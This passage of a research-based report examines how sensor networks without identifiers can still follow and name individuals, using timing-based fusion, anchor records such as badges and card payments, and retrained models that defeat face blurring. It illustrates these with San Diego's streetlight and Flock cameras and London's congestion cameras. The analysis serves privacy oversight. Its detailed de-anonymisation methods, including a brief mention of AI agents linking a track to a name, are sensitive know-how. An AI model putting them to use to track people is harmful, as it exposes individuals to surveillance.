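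Without an identifier, the network has to recognise people by their bodies. Connecting five sightings on five different days takes four correct links. In the Karlsruhe tests, the best lidar system recognised people from another visit 78.4% of the time. If every link were that reliable and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 38% of the time (0.784⁴). Those tests involved 199 people, and in a city there would be many more people to confuse. With WiFi, the chance of getting all four links right would be close to zero.

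One wrong link can also make the search fail. If an observer looks for a track containing four known sightings, and the network has assigned one of them to somebody else, the right track no longer matches. Software can allow for an error by accepting tracks that contain three of the four sightings, but then more strangers' tracks match as well.

Sensors link sightings within a single visit most reliably, but these sightings reveal the least, because people walking down the same street pass the same sensors in the same order. Sightings from different days much more quickly narrow down who someone could be, but current gait systems often fail to link them. This failure is probably people's strongest technical protection against being singled out by a network of sensors that don't record identifiers, and better recognition software would weaken it.

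The sensors must also be in the right places. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* studied students' phones, which had come within range of a median of 22,000 routers each. Knowing the positions of only about 20 of a student's routers was enough to locate that student 90% of the time, and for some students four were enough. The important places differ from person to person but tend to include a home and a workplace, where a city has few sensors. A traffic department with sensors at 500 junctions might record somebody hundreds of times without learning where they live.

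An office with sensors on every floor covers the place where its staff spend most of the working day, and anyone with a seating plan can name the person whose track ends at the same desk every morning. A sensor facing a quiet street can also identify someone if their track begins at the same front door every morning, as a dot in the Baltimore photographs might. A track that begins at the door of a tower block with 200 flats doesn't show which flat the person lives in.

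Finally, the observer needs outside information that matches the sensor's records. Fixed sensors may be better than phones for this, because their positions are known exactly and most keep accurate time. The observer can compare a photograph posted online from a particular junction at 8:14 with the sensor's records for that minute. Similarly, New York released records of taxi trips with the cabs' numbers weakly disguised, and press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs often showed the number. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that people could combine the two to track celebrities' journeys.

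## Joining sensors so that one named record labels a whole track

A photograph with a known time can identify the person in one sighting at one junction. That name can be attached to the rest of the person's movements only if someone can work out which sightings from other sensors are of the same person. Engineers call this matching *sensor fusion*, and much of it is arithmetic about time and distance that doesn't require knowing who anyone is.

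### How software joins two sightings

If a camera covers one junction and a lidar unit covers another 400 metres away, the software has to work out which of the people who left the first junction is now arriving at the second.

Joining two sensors starts with putting them on the same clock and the same map. In *An Integrated Fusion Engine for Early Threat Detection Demonstrated in Public-Space Trials*, Bouma, Villani and colleagues (2023) describe doing this for INSTEAD, a system that follows people between security sensors. Their computers took the time from one server and gave every position in metres from one agreed point. The Linux clocks were accurate to within about 10 milliseconds, and the Windows clocks were out by 10 to 150. A person walks only about 20 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so an error that size rarely matters. But a clock that is two seconds out shifts a walker's position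 by nearly three metres, enough for the system to mistake one person for another walking just behind.

The software then rules out unlikely pairs. Few people on foot average less than 0.8 metres per second or more than 2.5, so someone who leaves the first junction at 8:00:00 should reach the second between 8:02:40 and 8:08:20. If 10,000 people pass the second junction between six in the morning and midnight, about nine a minute, roughly 50 arrive in that window. Someone who catches a bus or stops for coffee falls outside it. A wider window would include them, but it would also include more strangers.

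Next, the software scores each remaining pair, which it can do by multiplying likelihood ratios. If a similar coat is 20 times more likely for the same person than for a stranger, and the arrival time is three times more likely, the two together are 60 times more likely, provided they are independent. Where sensors cover the same area, software can compare whole paths instead. *Opt-in Camera* (2024) scores each person in a video by the average distance between their path and a radio tag's.

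Choosing the best partner for each person separately can go wrong, so the software looks for the best set of pairs overall. Suppose two tags and two people in a video lie these average distances apart:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag A | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Tag B | 1.1 m | 3.0 m |

A program that takes the closest pair first joins tag A to person 1, which leaves tag B with person 2, three metres away. Joining A to 2 and B to 1 is much better, because it cuts the total distance from 4.0 metres to 2.3. *Opt-in Camera* solves the matching as a single optimisation problem. It allows each stretch of video track at most one tag and never gives one tag to two people who are in view at the same time. It also rejects any pair farther apart than a cut-off distance, so people without tags can stay unmatched.

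Finally, the software adds the new sighting to the track, updates the person's position, speed and appearance, and works out when they could reach the next sensor. To make up for delays in its network, INSTEAD also predicted where each person would be a second later, with an average error of 33 centimetres.

### How a name spreads along a track

Suppose a woman parks at 7:55, walks past two junctions, buys coffee at 8:14 and enters her office at 8:31. The car park has her number plate, the bank has the name behind her card, and her employer has the name behind her badge. If software has joined the sightings of her into one track, any one of these records is enough to put her name on the whole track, including the part before that record was made. To do this, whoever runs the sensors needs access to the record or to someone who will look it up.

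Shops can work backwards in this way to target advertising. *Efficient Pipelines for Vision-Based Context Sensing* (2020) describes a system called TAR, which follows shoppers on video and picks up the Bluetooth identifier from each shopper's phone. The phone's signal strengthens and weakens as the shopper moves, and TAR finds the video track whose movements best fit that pattern, allowing for one series to run slightly faster or slower than the other. It can then use where the shopper has already been to choose an advertisement. TAR doesn't need the shopper's legal name, because the phone's identifier is enough to reach its owner.

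*Finding suspects in multiple cameras for improved railway protection* describes a live demonstration at a railway station in Poland. Software showed an operator only the people who looked similar to a suspect, so that the operator could find out faster where the suspect had come from or gone next.

A named record can label past sightings only if the operator has kept them. If the operator keeps unnamed sightings for 30 days, a card payment on the last day could name the whole month, provided that the software can link the person's visits. A regular anchor can supply that link. For example, an employee who scans a badge every morning is identified again each day, so the system only has to track them within the day. The sensors in the Karlsruhe tests mostly did this kind of recognition almost perfectly, including WiFi, which failed to recognise people on a return visit. A badge reader at the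 door therefore removes much of the protection that staff would get from this failure.

A track with no anchor may still be linked to a name if it shows where the person lives and works, as the AI agents in the Swiss test demonstrated.

### How often a match is right

More candidates mean more false matches, as with a face watchlist. To work out how many matches are right, let *h* be the hit rate, the chance that the matcher accepts the right person, *f* the chance that it accepts any particular stranger, and *N* the number of candidates, including the right one. On average, the share of accepted matches that are correct is about

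*h* / (*h* + (*N* − 1)*f*).

For a matcher with a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-match rate, this gives:

| Candidates | False matches expected | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

When this matcher searches a whole day's 10,000 passers-by, it produces about ten false matches for every true one. If travel times first narrow the candidates to 50, a match is right about 95% of the time. Comparing timestamps therefore helps as much as a 200-fold lower false-match rate would, and it takes almost no computation.

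The 95% figure holds only if the person is certain to have gone on to the second junction. If only half of the people leaving the first junction do so, the figure falls to about 91%, and if one in ten does, to about 66%. Published tests often miss this problem. Cunico and Cristani (2024) point out in *Multi-Camera Industrial Open-Set Person Re-Identification and Tracking* that most research uses closed-set tests, in which everyone is on the list. The false-match rate also varies with the crowd. When half the people on a street are wearing dark coats, as on a wet November morning, a matcher that relies on clothing will confuse many more people than its average false-match rate suggests.

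### The INSTEAD trial in Rome

Bouma and colleagues tested INSTEAD for nine days in May 2022 at Anagnina, a busy metro station in Rome. One sensor at the start of a corridor checked for hidden weapons and explosives, and a laser device at the end checked for traces of explosives. INSTEAD had to link the two so that a suspicious reading stayed attached to the right person and a guard's smart glasses could display that person's picture.

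The system used two cameras whose views did not overlap. The researchers had switched off the cameras in between to make the task harder, and the software blurred every face. It recognised people mostly by their clothing. A depth-measuring camera then took over and followed the person to the second sensor. The researchers had retrained the recognition model for the station, because such models usually perform worse in a new place.

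Volunteers made 586 passages through the corridor. The system delivered the right picture and data for 97.4% of them and correctly handed the person over to the last stage for 97.6%. Bouma and colleagues found no errors by the recognition model. Of the 12 errors in the first video stage, seven happened because people walked so close together that one hid another. Two more happened because a volunteer came back too soon and the software matched the second appearance to the first.

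These are good results for an easy version of the problem. Volunteers walked in groups of up to four through an area closed to everyone else, passing the first sensor about two seconds apart. Each group waited at least four minutes after the one before, so the recognition model had very few people to choose from. About 28,000 commuters use the station each day. If they all took one corridor between 6 a.m. and midnight, they would pass every 2.3 seconds on average, and with random spacing more than half would be less than two seconds behind the person in front. Bouma and colleagues recommend a test in an uncontrolled crowd, and want a person to be able to check each match.

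Joining the weapon alerts to people worked less well, at 93.4%. In five cases the system attributed one weapon to two people, mainly because the computers' clocks disagreed by more than the time between the walkers. The software attaches a weapon alert from one sensor to a track from another, just as it would attach a name. If it attaches the alert to the wrong person, the guard gets a picture of someone who wasn't carrying a weapon.

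The trial also shows that blurring faces gives people little protection. Bouma and colleagues present the blurring as a privacy measure, and it does stop staff from recognising a face, but the software still followed people across a gap between cameras without using their faces.

### Matching one type of sensor against another

In Rome, tracking passed from one camera to another. Joining a camera at one junction to a lidar unit at the next is harder, because the signals have little in common. Engineers usually reduce both to a similar form, turning the camera footage into an outline and the lidar data into an image of distances. They then train a network to give the same person similar embeddings from either.

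Lu and Cheng (2026), in *Text-guided Feature Disentanglement for Cross-modal Gait Recognition*, tested a model that matches camera and lidar recordings of people by how they walk, using 800 people it had not trained on. Given a camera recording, the model ranked a lidar recording of the same person first 55.9% of the time, and 61.7% of the time in the other direction. On a second dataset, recorded outdoors with 695 people also new to the model, the figures were 52.1% and 57.9%. At night they fell to about 11% on the first dataset, which Lu and Cheng attribute to the difference between day and night recordings on top of the difference between sensors.

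Installing both sensors at both places works much better. In *LiCAF*, Deng, Xiong and Feng (2024) combined camera and lidar recordings from the first of those datasets and reached 93.9%. So a city with a mixture of devices can join sightings much less reliably than one with both a camera and a lidar at every junction.

None of these tests used timing. In Lu and Cheng's first test, the right person was among the top five 78.1% of the time from camera to lidar and 82.5% from lidar to camera. If travel time removed all but 50 of the 800 candidates, regardless of what they looked like, it would usually remove the few strangers ranked above the right person. The right person would then come first at least 73% of the time from camera to lidar and 78% from lidar to camera. This rough calculation suggests that a weak matcher could be useful between neighbouring junctions.

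Matching people across sensor types is harder after they change clothes. In *MMGait*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,015 people with a colour camera, an infrared camera, a depth camera, lidar and radar. The participants walked normally, with a backpack, and in different clothes. The researchers trained their models on 300 people and tested them on the other 715, always comparing recordings from different directions. Matching one sensor type against another succeeded 51.2% of the time on average when the person had put on a backpack, and 19.4% after a change of clothes. The average excludes radar, which was too weak on its own.

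Outlines from the colour and infrared cameras matched each other best, at 84.9% when people carried a backpack. Depth cameras and lidar matched only 36.2% of the time, although both measure distance. Mixing sensors therefore makes tracking somewhat harder, especially from one day to the next. But where a camera and a lidar unit cover the same spot, software can join their tracks by position alone, without comparing the signals.

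### Following people on camera without their faces

Veritone's Track, which follows people by clothing and build, can combine footage from police body cameras, drones, doorbell cameras and public YouTube videos, according to MIT Technology Review. The company said the software uses skin tone to tell people apart but does not let users search by it. In 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Veritone's chief executive claimed a live version was less than a year away.

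Footage from so many owners rarely shares an accurate clock or map, so matching relies more on appearance and false matches become more likely. MIT Technology Review saw a demonstration of Track but reported no error rate. Ten false matches for each true one may not bother a detective, who can watch eleven clips and discard ten, but a system that named people automatically at that error rate would usually name the wrong person.

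Recognition across cameras is also an add-on for people counters. Isarsoft's *What is Re-ID?* (2026) promotes it as a way to avoid counting someone twice when they leave one camera's view and reappear in another's. A shop may want only an accurate total, but the software has to recognise individuals to produce it.

Flock, an American company best known for cameras that read number plates, has moved in the same direction. Its FreeForm search lets police look for people as well as vehicles by appearance (Chemello, 2026, *Surprise, Surprise*), and it is testing a tool that identifies people from their driving habits (Bonk, 2026, *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*). A camera that records both a plate and the person getting out of the car could supply the anchor and the start of the track in one image.

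### Whether errors pile up

A long track needs many joins, and each can fail. The chances of success multiply, as they did for lidar sightings on different days. If each join is correct 99% of the time, a track with ten joins has all of them correct about 90% of the time. At 95% per join, that falls to 60%. At 60% per join, roughly what Lu and Cheng achieved between camera and lidar, it falls to less than 1%. In the Rome trial, the three stages of the hand-over succeeded 98.5%, 99.5% and 99.7% of the time, and the product of these rates is almost exactly the overall success rate of 97.6%.

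A wrong link also does more damage than random noise, because the software keeps following the wrong person until its next mistake. If it swaps two people in a crowd, each person's record then shows the other's movements.

But the objection mainly concerns long chains without anchors. Suppose an employee uses a badge on entering and leaving a building, with ten links in between. No sighting is then more than five links from a badge record, and if each link is 95% likely to be correct, all five are correct 77% of the time. The exit record also helps to detect errors, because a wrong link would usually lead to somebody else's badge. That would show that there was a mistake, though not where. The mistake would go unnoticed only if a second one happened to undo it.

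Even a short chain of links can do harm. Two links might be enough to connect someone at a clinic's door to a number plate in its car park, and if each link is right 95% of the time, both would be right about 90% of the time. Errors also cluster where people crowd together, so average accuracy understates how well software can follow someone along a quiet street.

### Combining sensors promoted as private

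Building owners might install lidar, thermal cameras, radar and WiFi sensing together to avoid using video cameras, but they usually judge the risk one device at a time. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a survey of methods for recognising what people do while protecting their identity, finds that researchers have also mostly studied each type of data separately. It warns that gender and age leaked by an audio recording could help to identify someone from the movement of their skeleton.

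Hou and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence that a weak sensor can help when combined with another. Radar alone picked the right person only 1% to 2% of the time when its data was put in the same form as the other sensors' data. After a change of clothes, outlines from the colour camera alone scored 47.0%, and adding radar raised the score to 60.1%. The combined model's extra complexity probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding infrared outlines to the same design raised the score by only 1.2 points. Radar probably helped because it measures distance and movement, which an outline shows poorly. A single model that combined nine kinds of data from the five sensors reached 83.5%.

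However, every combination that Hou and colleagues tested included an outline from the colour camera. They showed that adding radar to a camera improves recognition of people, but they did not test how well radar, lidar and depth sensors work together without a colour camera.

A few experiments come closer to the conditions of a building without cameras. In home tests by Xu and colleagues, adding WiFi to sound improved recognition only slightly on an unfamiliar path. But WiFi tracked a person's position more steadily than sound did, so combining them may help tracking more than the small gain in recognition suggests. An office study by Gao and colleagues did not try to identify anyone. It scored air, light and loudness readings only together, so its results cannot show how much combining them helped.

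Researchers have therefore done little to measure how combining supposedly private sensors affects recognition. An operator who replaces every camera with lidar, radar and thermal sensors cannot yet know whether the sensors together recognise returning visitors better than the best one alone. Testing this on the MultiGait recordings, which cover the same walks with all of these sensors, could supply much of the answer, but Todt and colleagues leave that to future work.

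## When sensors bought for one purpose are used to follow people

Most evidence on whether people with access to sensors will use them to follow individuals comes from cities that bought the sensors for one purpose and later used them for another.

*Change of purpose* means using data or equipment for something other than what it was introduced to do. It takes three forms, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

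| Form | What is new | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user of old data | Who sees the records | Detectives request video that a traffic contractor has stored | Rules on access, quick deletion |
| New model run on old data | What software can extract from the records | A police force runs Veritone's Track on months of recordings made before it bought the software | Quick deletion |
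| New feature on installed hardware | What the device or its software does from now on | A supplier adds a search for pedestrians to cameras that a town bought to read number plates | Fresh approval for each new function, or hardware that cannot perform it |

A detective or a new model can search only as far back as a city keeps its video. If the city keeps it for ten years, footage of people who walked past in the first year can be analyzed with software that didn't exist then. Deleting old recordings doesn't protect people who pass after the operator switches on a new feature. A new feature may also be harder to notice than a search of old video, because a detective has to ask whoever holds the video, while a supplier can update the software on thousands of devices remotely.

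### San Diego buys streetlights

In December 2016, San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the City Council to approve a deal with General Electric. The company would fit energy-saving lamps to the city's streetlights and lend the city about $30 million for the work. The city would repay the loan over 13 years from its savings on electricity. The deal also included sensors on more than 3,000 of the lights to measure traffic, parking and conditions in the air. The sensors accounted for about $10 million of the total, according to *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation* (Wray, 2020).

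Each sensor unit had a camera, and some had microphones. Software turned the images into counts that the city meant to publish, while an outside company stored the video for five days. According to the local news organisation Voice of San Diego, the cameras could not turn or tilt, and in 2019 they could not recognise faces or read number plates.

The council approved the deal after hearings that lasted a few minutes, where members asked mostly about the interest rate and maintenance. Nobody asked about a page in the paperwork that listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" next to "Pedestrian Planning" and "Parking". One councilman, Chris Cate, later remembered that surveillance had come up at a private briefing, where city staff assured him that the police could not get the raw video.

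The police took more than a year to realise that the streetlights held cameras. In mid-2018, detectives investigating a killing in the city centre noticed one nearby. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) quotes Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon, who recalled that "the camera was exactly where the crime scene was". From August 2018 officers could obtain recordings with the city's permission, and by the end of the year they had direct access.

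The police department posted its own rules for using the recordings in March 2019, seven months after it began using them. The city's sustainability officials, who by then ran the streetlights, also wrote rules, but these let the police chief decide which officers could see the video. The public learned of the arrangement mainly from the press, and the city held a meeting to explain it more than two years after the council vote.

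Officers eventually used the video in more than 200 investigations. That is about two a week over the roughly two years before the shutdown, which suggests that they treated the cameras as a source of evidence on particular crimes, as the department had promised. During the Black Lives Matter protests in May and June 2020, the police accessed the network at least 35 times within five days, an average of at least seven times a day. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one investigation may involve several accesses. Officers were also now using the cameras to investigate vandalism and looting at demonstrations, although the city had assured residents that the police would use them for serious crimes.

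None of these accounts describes software that recognised passers-by. Officers watched recordings of places where they already knew something had happened. So San Diego's first network is evidence that people with access will find a reason to look for individuals, but not that such sensors can track anyone automatically.

### Cameras without an off switch

The city's contract ran out in June 2020. Ubicquia, a Florida company that had taken over the business, stopped collecting the traffic and environmental data that the city had bought the sensors for, but agreed to keep supplying the police with video of serious incidents. This arrangement lasted about three months.

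The mayor, Kevin Faulconer, first accepted this arrangement and then, under pressure from campaigners and some council members, asked the company to end it. A proposal to put the police in charge of the network had already collapsed. In September 2020 the mayor's office announced that the lights could no longer transmit data.

The cameras nevertheless kept recording, because the city could not cut their power without also turning off the lamps. Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* quotes emails in which Ubicquia's chief executive offered to write code for a software switch, since "the units were not designed for this originally". In a later email, the executive told officials that the company would do as they asked once the city had paid for earlier work. The city cut the internet connection instead. Police officers with a warrant could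 still download video by hand at a streetlight within five days, until the units broke down for lack of maintenance.

The project also did poorly at its original job. Marx writes that maintaining the system cost far more than it saved in energy, and that the city never produced the public data it had promised. In 2019, however, Marx had reported for Voice of San Diego that app developers could obtain some of the data, so the failure may have been only partial.

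### The ordinance and the cameras' return

San Diego responded with a law on surveillance technology in general, modelled on Oakland's. The city council first voted for it in November 2020 and gave it final approval in 2022. A department that wants to use such technology must assess its impact, write a policy for its use and present both at public meetings in all nine council districts. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then gives its opinion, and the council makes a decision, which it reviews every year.

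The law covered equipment that the city already had, and staff found more than 300 items. At nine meetings each, reviewing them would take about 2,700 meetings. Wray (2023) reported in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* that not one item had completed the process by July 2023, and that the council moved the deadline from that September to 2026. Without the extension, the city would probably have had to stop using tools that it relied on daily. The extension also let most of its existing surveillance equipment operate for three more years without the review that the streetlights had inspired.

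Streetlight cameras were among the first proposals to reach the board. In March 2023 the police asked for 500 new ones, again from Ubicquia but this time with number-plate readers. The board advised the council to refuse because the police had provided too little information about the suppliers, the software and data security. The ordinance was part of the problem because it required staff to get the council's approval before engaging a supplier, while the board wanted to know about the supplier before giving its advice.

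On 1 August 2023 the council approved the cameras by seven votes to two and the plate readers by six to three. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* reported that the majority thought the new rules had worked as intended. Council member Vivian Moreno accepted the cameras but voted against the plate readers because she feared immigration authorities could get the data.

The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* for the cameras made the change of purpose official. The network would serve criminal investigations and emergencies, and would no longer collect counts of pedestrians, bicycles or vehicles. Those counts had been the reason for buying cameras in 2016, and they reveal far less about individuals than the video, which the police kept. The policy ruled out face recognition and gunshot detection, and required a public council vote before the cameras could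 be linked to any other technology.

### San Diego in November 2026

The plate readers came from Flock, whose FreeForm tool searches for people as well as cars. They made a searchable record of every passing vehicle and kept it for 30 days. Opposition grew as federal immigration arrests increased, and in October 2026 a council committee voted to end the contract.

On 12 November, news broke that the police had allegedly used the plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a civilian with whom the officer was allegedly in a relationship. The civilian was a victim of domestic violence. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster KPBS reposted by the campaign group PANA, describes how quickly the readers lost support. The mayor, Todd Gloria, had said in October that limiting plate readers would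 make life easier for criminals, but he promised not to veto a decision to end the programme. Councilman Raul Campillo still called the readers a proven tool, but he withdrew his support and demanded an audit.

If the allegation is right, the police tracked people by name without any gait or face software, because number plates linked the records to each person. They wouldn't have had to look up the names, since they started with people they had already identified.

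On 16 November the council withdrew its permission for the plate readers by seven votes to none, with two members absent. It also rejected the policy for the streetlight cameras, by five to two, because the contract of nearly $12 million did not allow the city to drop one system and keep the other, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators who were winding the system down had lost access. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) noted that the hardware was still up. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services, and Ubicquia agreed to take the cameras down at no cost to the city. Recordings the police had already saved as evidence will be kept, and the city is working with Flock to erase the rest. These details come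 from PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that PANA reposted.

The ordinance did not keep the cameras out, because the council could overrule its own board and did. But it gave the council a yearly chance to change its mind, and the council president moved that date up by a month after the news about the officer. The shutdown also went much better than in 2020, when the mayor's order left cameras running on their poles. This time the police lost access within a day, because an administrator could cut off the service they depended on and no one had to remove a camera.

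### Flock's cameras and searches

Flock's cameras were always meant for police work, so their change of purpose is subtler. Towns bought them to photograph passing vehicles. The cameras send the pictures to Flock's servers, where software appears to read the plate and note the vehicle's colour, make and model. The police can then search the results by time and place.

In September 2026, a group of hackers took down one of Flock's cameras, copied its storage and found an encryption key there, although Flock had advertised on-device encryption as a protection. The technology news site 404 Media and the magazine WIRED analysed the files together. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked. Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that the software detected people and bicycles as well as vehicles and plates. It could produce dozens of images of one passing car, and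 logs covering several weeks recorded more than a million images. It sometimes picked out bumper stickers, and in one case a flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

A company might install a person detector only to blur pedestrians or leave them out. The only way to find out whether anyone uses Flock's system to look for people on foot is to check what the police search for.

Officers who search Flock's network pick the type of offence from a list that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, an investigation for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) obtained logs from the police in Plano, Illinois. More than 1,200 searches that reached the town's cameras carried that label. They came from police forces across Illinois, in neighbouring states and in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles away. Many were for a particular vehicle, but others were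 for people on foot. One search by the Norcross police in January reached 6,098 camera networks.

Biddle is sure that these searches are a tiny fraction of the national total. Their share may be larger than that, because a search that covers thousands of networks should appear in each network's log. Plano's logs would then be missing only the searches that left Plano out. The logs record what officers typed or selected but not what they found, and nobody has reported how often a search for a pedestrian picked out the right person.

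Flock did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. In public, its executives talk about rescued children and arrested rapists. Those cases may well be real, but they don't address the point about loitering, since the same search box can be used for both kinds of search.

The uses of sensors expand in more than one way. The FreeForm search that Chemello described adds a new feature to installed hardware, while sharing gives new users access to old data. Records from the cameras in Alpharetta, Georgia, were open to more than 2,000 organisations, including colleges and airports, and local officers elsewhere ran searches for federal immigration agents. Sometimes the user, the data and the software stay the same and only the offence becomes less serious, as when police in San Diego went from homicide to vandalism cases. A rule that permits use "for law enforcement" cannot prevent this,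 but a list of permitted offences might, if somebody checks the logs against it.

### London's congestion charge cameras

London's police gained access to the city's traffic-charging cameras in stages, through public decisions. The congestion charge began in 2003. Roadside cameras read the plates of vehicles in the central zone so that Transport for London can bill their drivers. At first the police had to ask for records case by case. In July 2007 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, signed a certificate exempting the data sharing from parts of the Data Protection Act, so that the Metropolitan Police could receive the plate records in bulk and in real time for national security. In 2022 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, gave the force access to cameras installed to enforce the Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles.

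The cameras already read every plate, so they could serve new users without doing anything more. Nobody discovered them by accident, as the San Diego police did, and a politician was accountable for each step. This openness made the decisions easier to challenge, but the cameras' purpose still spread from billing drivers to counter-terrorism and then to ordinary crime.

### The police case

Supporters of police access argue that the cameras help solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. San Diego's police used streetlight video to investigate sexual assaults, fatal road accidents and homicides, including a deadly shooting at a fried-chicken restaurant. When the network went dark in 2020, Faulconer said police had used it to catch killers and clear innocent people.

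The video also helped to convict a sheriff's deputy. A streetlight camera recorded him fatally shooting a fleeing man outside the city's jail, and in 2026 a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. He had left the force by then. Campaigners against the cameras often worry about abuse by the police, and in this case the cameras provided evidence of it.

The cameras' overall effect is harder to judge. The figure of "more than 200 investigations" counts cases in which officers used video, including any they could have solved without it. Measuring the difference would require comparing similar crimes with and without a camera nearby, and neither the police nor their critics have offered such a comparison for San Diego. Marx cites research compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union suggesting that cameras may reduce property crime but do not deter violent crime. However, the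 police defend the cameras mainly as a way to find culprits afterwards, which cameras could do well without deterring anyone. The department was reportedly willing to pay $7 million to run the sensors for a few years, which suggests at least that it valued them.

The argument is strongest when officers know where and when a crime took place, because they then need only a few minutes of video from one or two cameras, and five days is usually long enough to ask for it. Nobody has to store anyone's movements for a month or search across states. The 30-day record of every passing car is more useful for finding a suspect's vehicle after the event, but it also allows somebody to reconstruct the movements of an officer's partner. A city could reasonably accept the video and refuse the 30-day record, though San Diego's bundled contract made that difficult.

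### Whether anyone foresaw it

People who ran the San Diego project tend to describe the police use as unforeseen. Erik Caldwell, a senior city official, said that in hindsight the city could have done better at informing the public and policymakers. Goodman and Paul argue instead that the contracts showed from the start that such use was likely, and that the city gave way openly. The contract referred to video cameras, gave the supplier ownership of all the processed data, and included a service providing photos and video from roads and car parks. In January 2020 the city attorney reported that the sensors collected data for purposes the council had approved, including public safety.

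Both accounts are accurate, but about different people. The supplier knew what it was selling, and General Electric had publicly described its lights as data-gathering machines. Most of the council members who voted for the lights did not know this, and neither did the police, who would hardly have waited until mid-2018 to ask for the video if surveillance had been the plan. The city's project director had stressed to reporters that the cameras did not capture video, at least for the time being.

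The possible uses listed in a contract are also a weak guide to what will happen. Gunshot detection appeared on the same page as surveillance, yet in 2019 it was still only a possibility. Surveillance became a practice because the video already existed, it cost the police little to use, and a camera happened to overlook a murder scene. Those conditions are common. Any city that stores video of its streets will eventually record a serious crime, and few officials would refuse to hand over the recording.

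The council approved 500 cameras in 2023, even though everyone knew by then what they could do, the police had stated their purpose openly, and the privacy board had objected in public. This suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. The council changed its mind three years later because it no longer trusted the people using the system, not because it had learned something new about the technology. So reading the contract closely, as Goodman and Paul recommend, would give a city the chance to refuse, but many cities would probably go ahead.

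A close reading would still help to catch terms that are hard to change later. In 2016, San Diego could have asked for a camera it could switch off separately from the lamp, counts without stored video, and ownership of the data. The supplier had little reason to offer these, because each additional use makes the equipment easier to sell. When the city's contract lapsed in 2020, Ubicquia's chief executive offered to keep giving the police video for free.

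## Limiting what a sensor takes in and sends out

A site can track people by name only if all five premises hold there, so any measure that reliably makes one of them false prevents such tracking. Engineers and city officials have quite a few of these measures to choose from.

| Premise | Measures aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Signals differ between people | Less detailed sensors, lower resolution, blurring, silhouettes, missing hardware, noise in WiFi signals |
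| The difference lasts from one occasion to the next | Identifiers that change daily, deletion of stored descriptions |
| Someone can join the records | Counting on the device, encrypted WiFi reports |
| One of the records carries a name | Short retention, which leaves less for a name to attach to |
| Someone with access has a reason | Notices, spot audits |

### Less detailed sensors and lower resolution

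Buyers who worry about privacy often replace the video camera with a thermal camera, a depth camera or lidar. This removes direct evidence of skin tone and hair colour, but in the MultiGait tests these sensors recognised returning visitors about as well as video did. Todt, Kablo and colleagues (2026), in *The city isn’t uploading me to TikTok*, also cite earlier work that recognised faces in thermal images. Software can infer age, gender and ethnic origin from video silhouettes, and they expect it to work on silhouettes from the other sensors too.

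Lowering the resolution far enough can also remove a person's outline. If a ceiling sensor divides a room four metres square into 8 by 8 cells, each cell is 50 centimetres wide. A person standing underneath fills one or two cells, which leaves software almost no shape to compare. But buyers can't judge by eye what resolution is safe, because the TAP3D network rebuilt body shapes from heat maps that look like blobs.

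Even if each person appears as a single cell, the sensor shows where they are, so software can still follow people through the room. Taking readings less often makes that harder. With one reading a minute, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 90 metres between readings, and position alone is enough to link two readings to the same person only if the building is nearly empty. A heating system can work with readings this far apart, but a system that holds a traffic light for a slow pedestrian needs several a second.

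### Blurring against an attacker who adapts

Blurring faces and reducing people to silhouettes are also meant to remove the differences between people. Silhouettes do little against gait software, which turns most images into silhouettes anyway. Software may also be able to identify a blurred face that nobody looking at the picture could recognize.

Researchers usually test a blur by giving blurred faces to a recognition model trained on clear ones and counting the failures. This measures how well an attacker who doesn't know about the blur would do. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how misleading that can be with a hypothetical program that cuts every photograph into squares and shuffles them the same way each time. A model trained on ordinary faces would probably fail, but anyone who knew the order could put the squares back. An attacker who learns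 which method an operator uses can apply it to photographs of known people and train a new model on the results.

Hanisch and colleagues tested that attack on ten ways of hiding a face. They used photographs of 1,000 people, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They retrained one model on altered photographs of 9,000 other people. The other recognition systems they tested, most of them trained on clear photographs, identified under 30% of the pictures for nine of the ten methods. The retrained model identified more than 60% of heavily blurred faces, and between 30% and 60% of faces reduced to about 19 coarse blocks across with random noise added.

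Three methods kept even the retrained model below 30%, including one that blends each face with similar faces and one that replaces it with a synthetic face. The researchers chose the settings to show how much the test matters, so their figures aren't a ranking of the methods.

They found the same problem with gait, using motion-capture recordings of 57 people. Models trained on clear recordings did no better than guessing on any of the altered ones. After retraining, models could recognise people from only the points on their legs, or from only the changes between one pose and the next. Accuracy stayed close to guessing under the heaviest noise, but they did not test whether recordings that noisy would still be useful.

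Accuracy also rose as the number of candidates fell, by more than easier guessing can explain. A blur that protects people in a test on 1,000 faces may therefore fail on a street, where travel times might cut the candidates from thousands to 50. No single recognition system did best against every method. One of the oldest techniques for recognising faces was the worst on clear photographs but beat most of the others on blurred ones. An operator who wants to rely on blurring should therefore ask whether the supplier tested the blur against several recognition models, each retrained on blurred images.

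### Counting on the device

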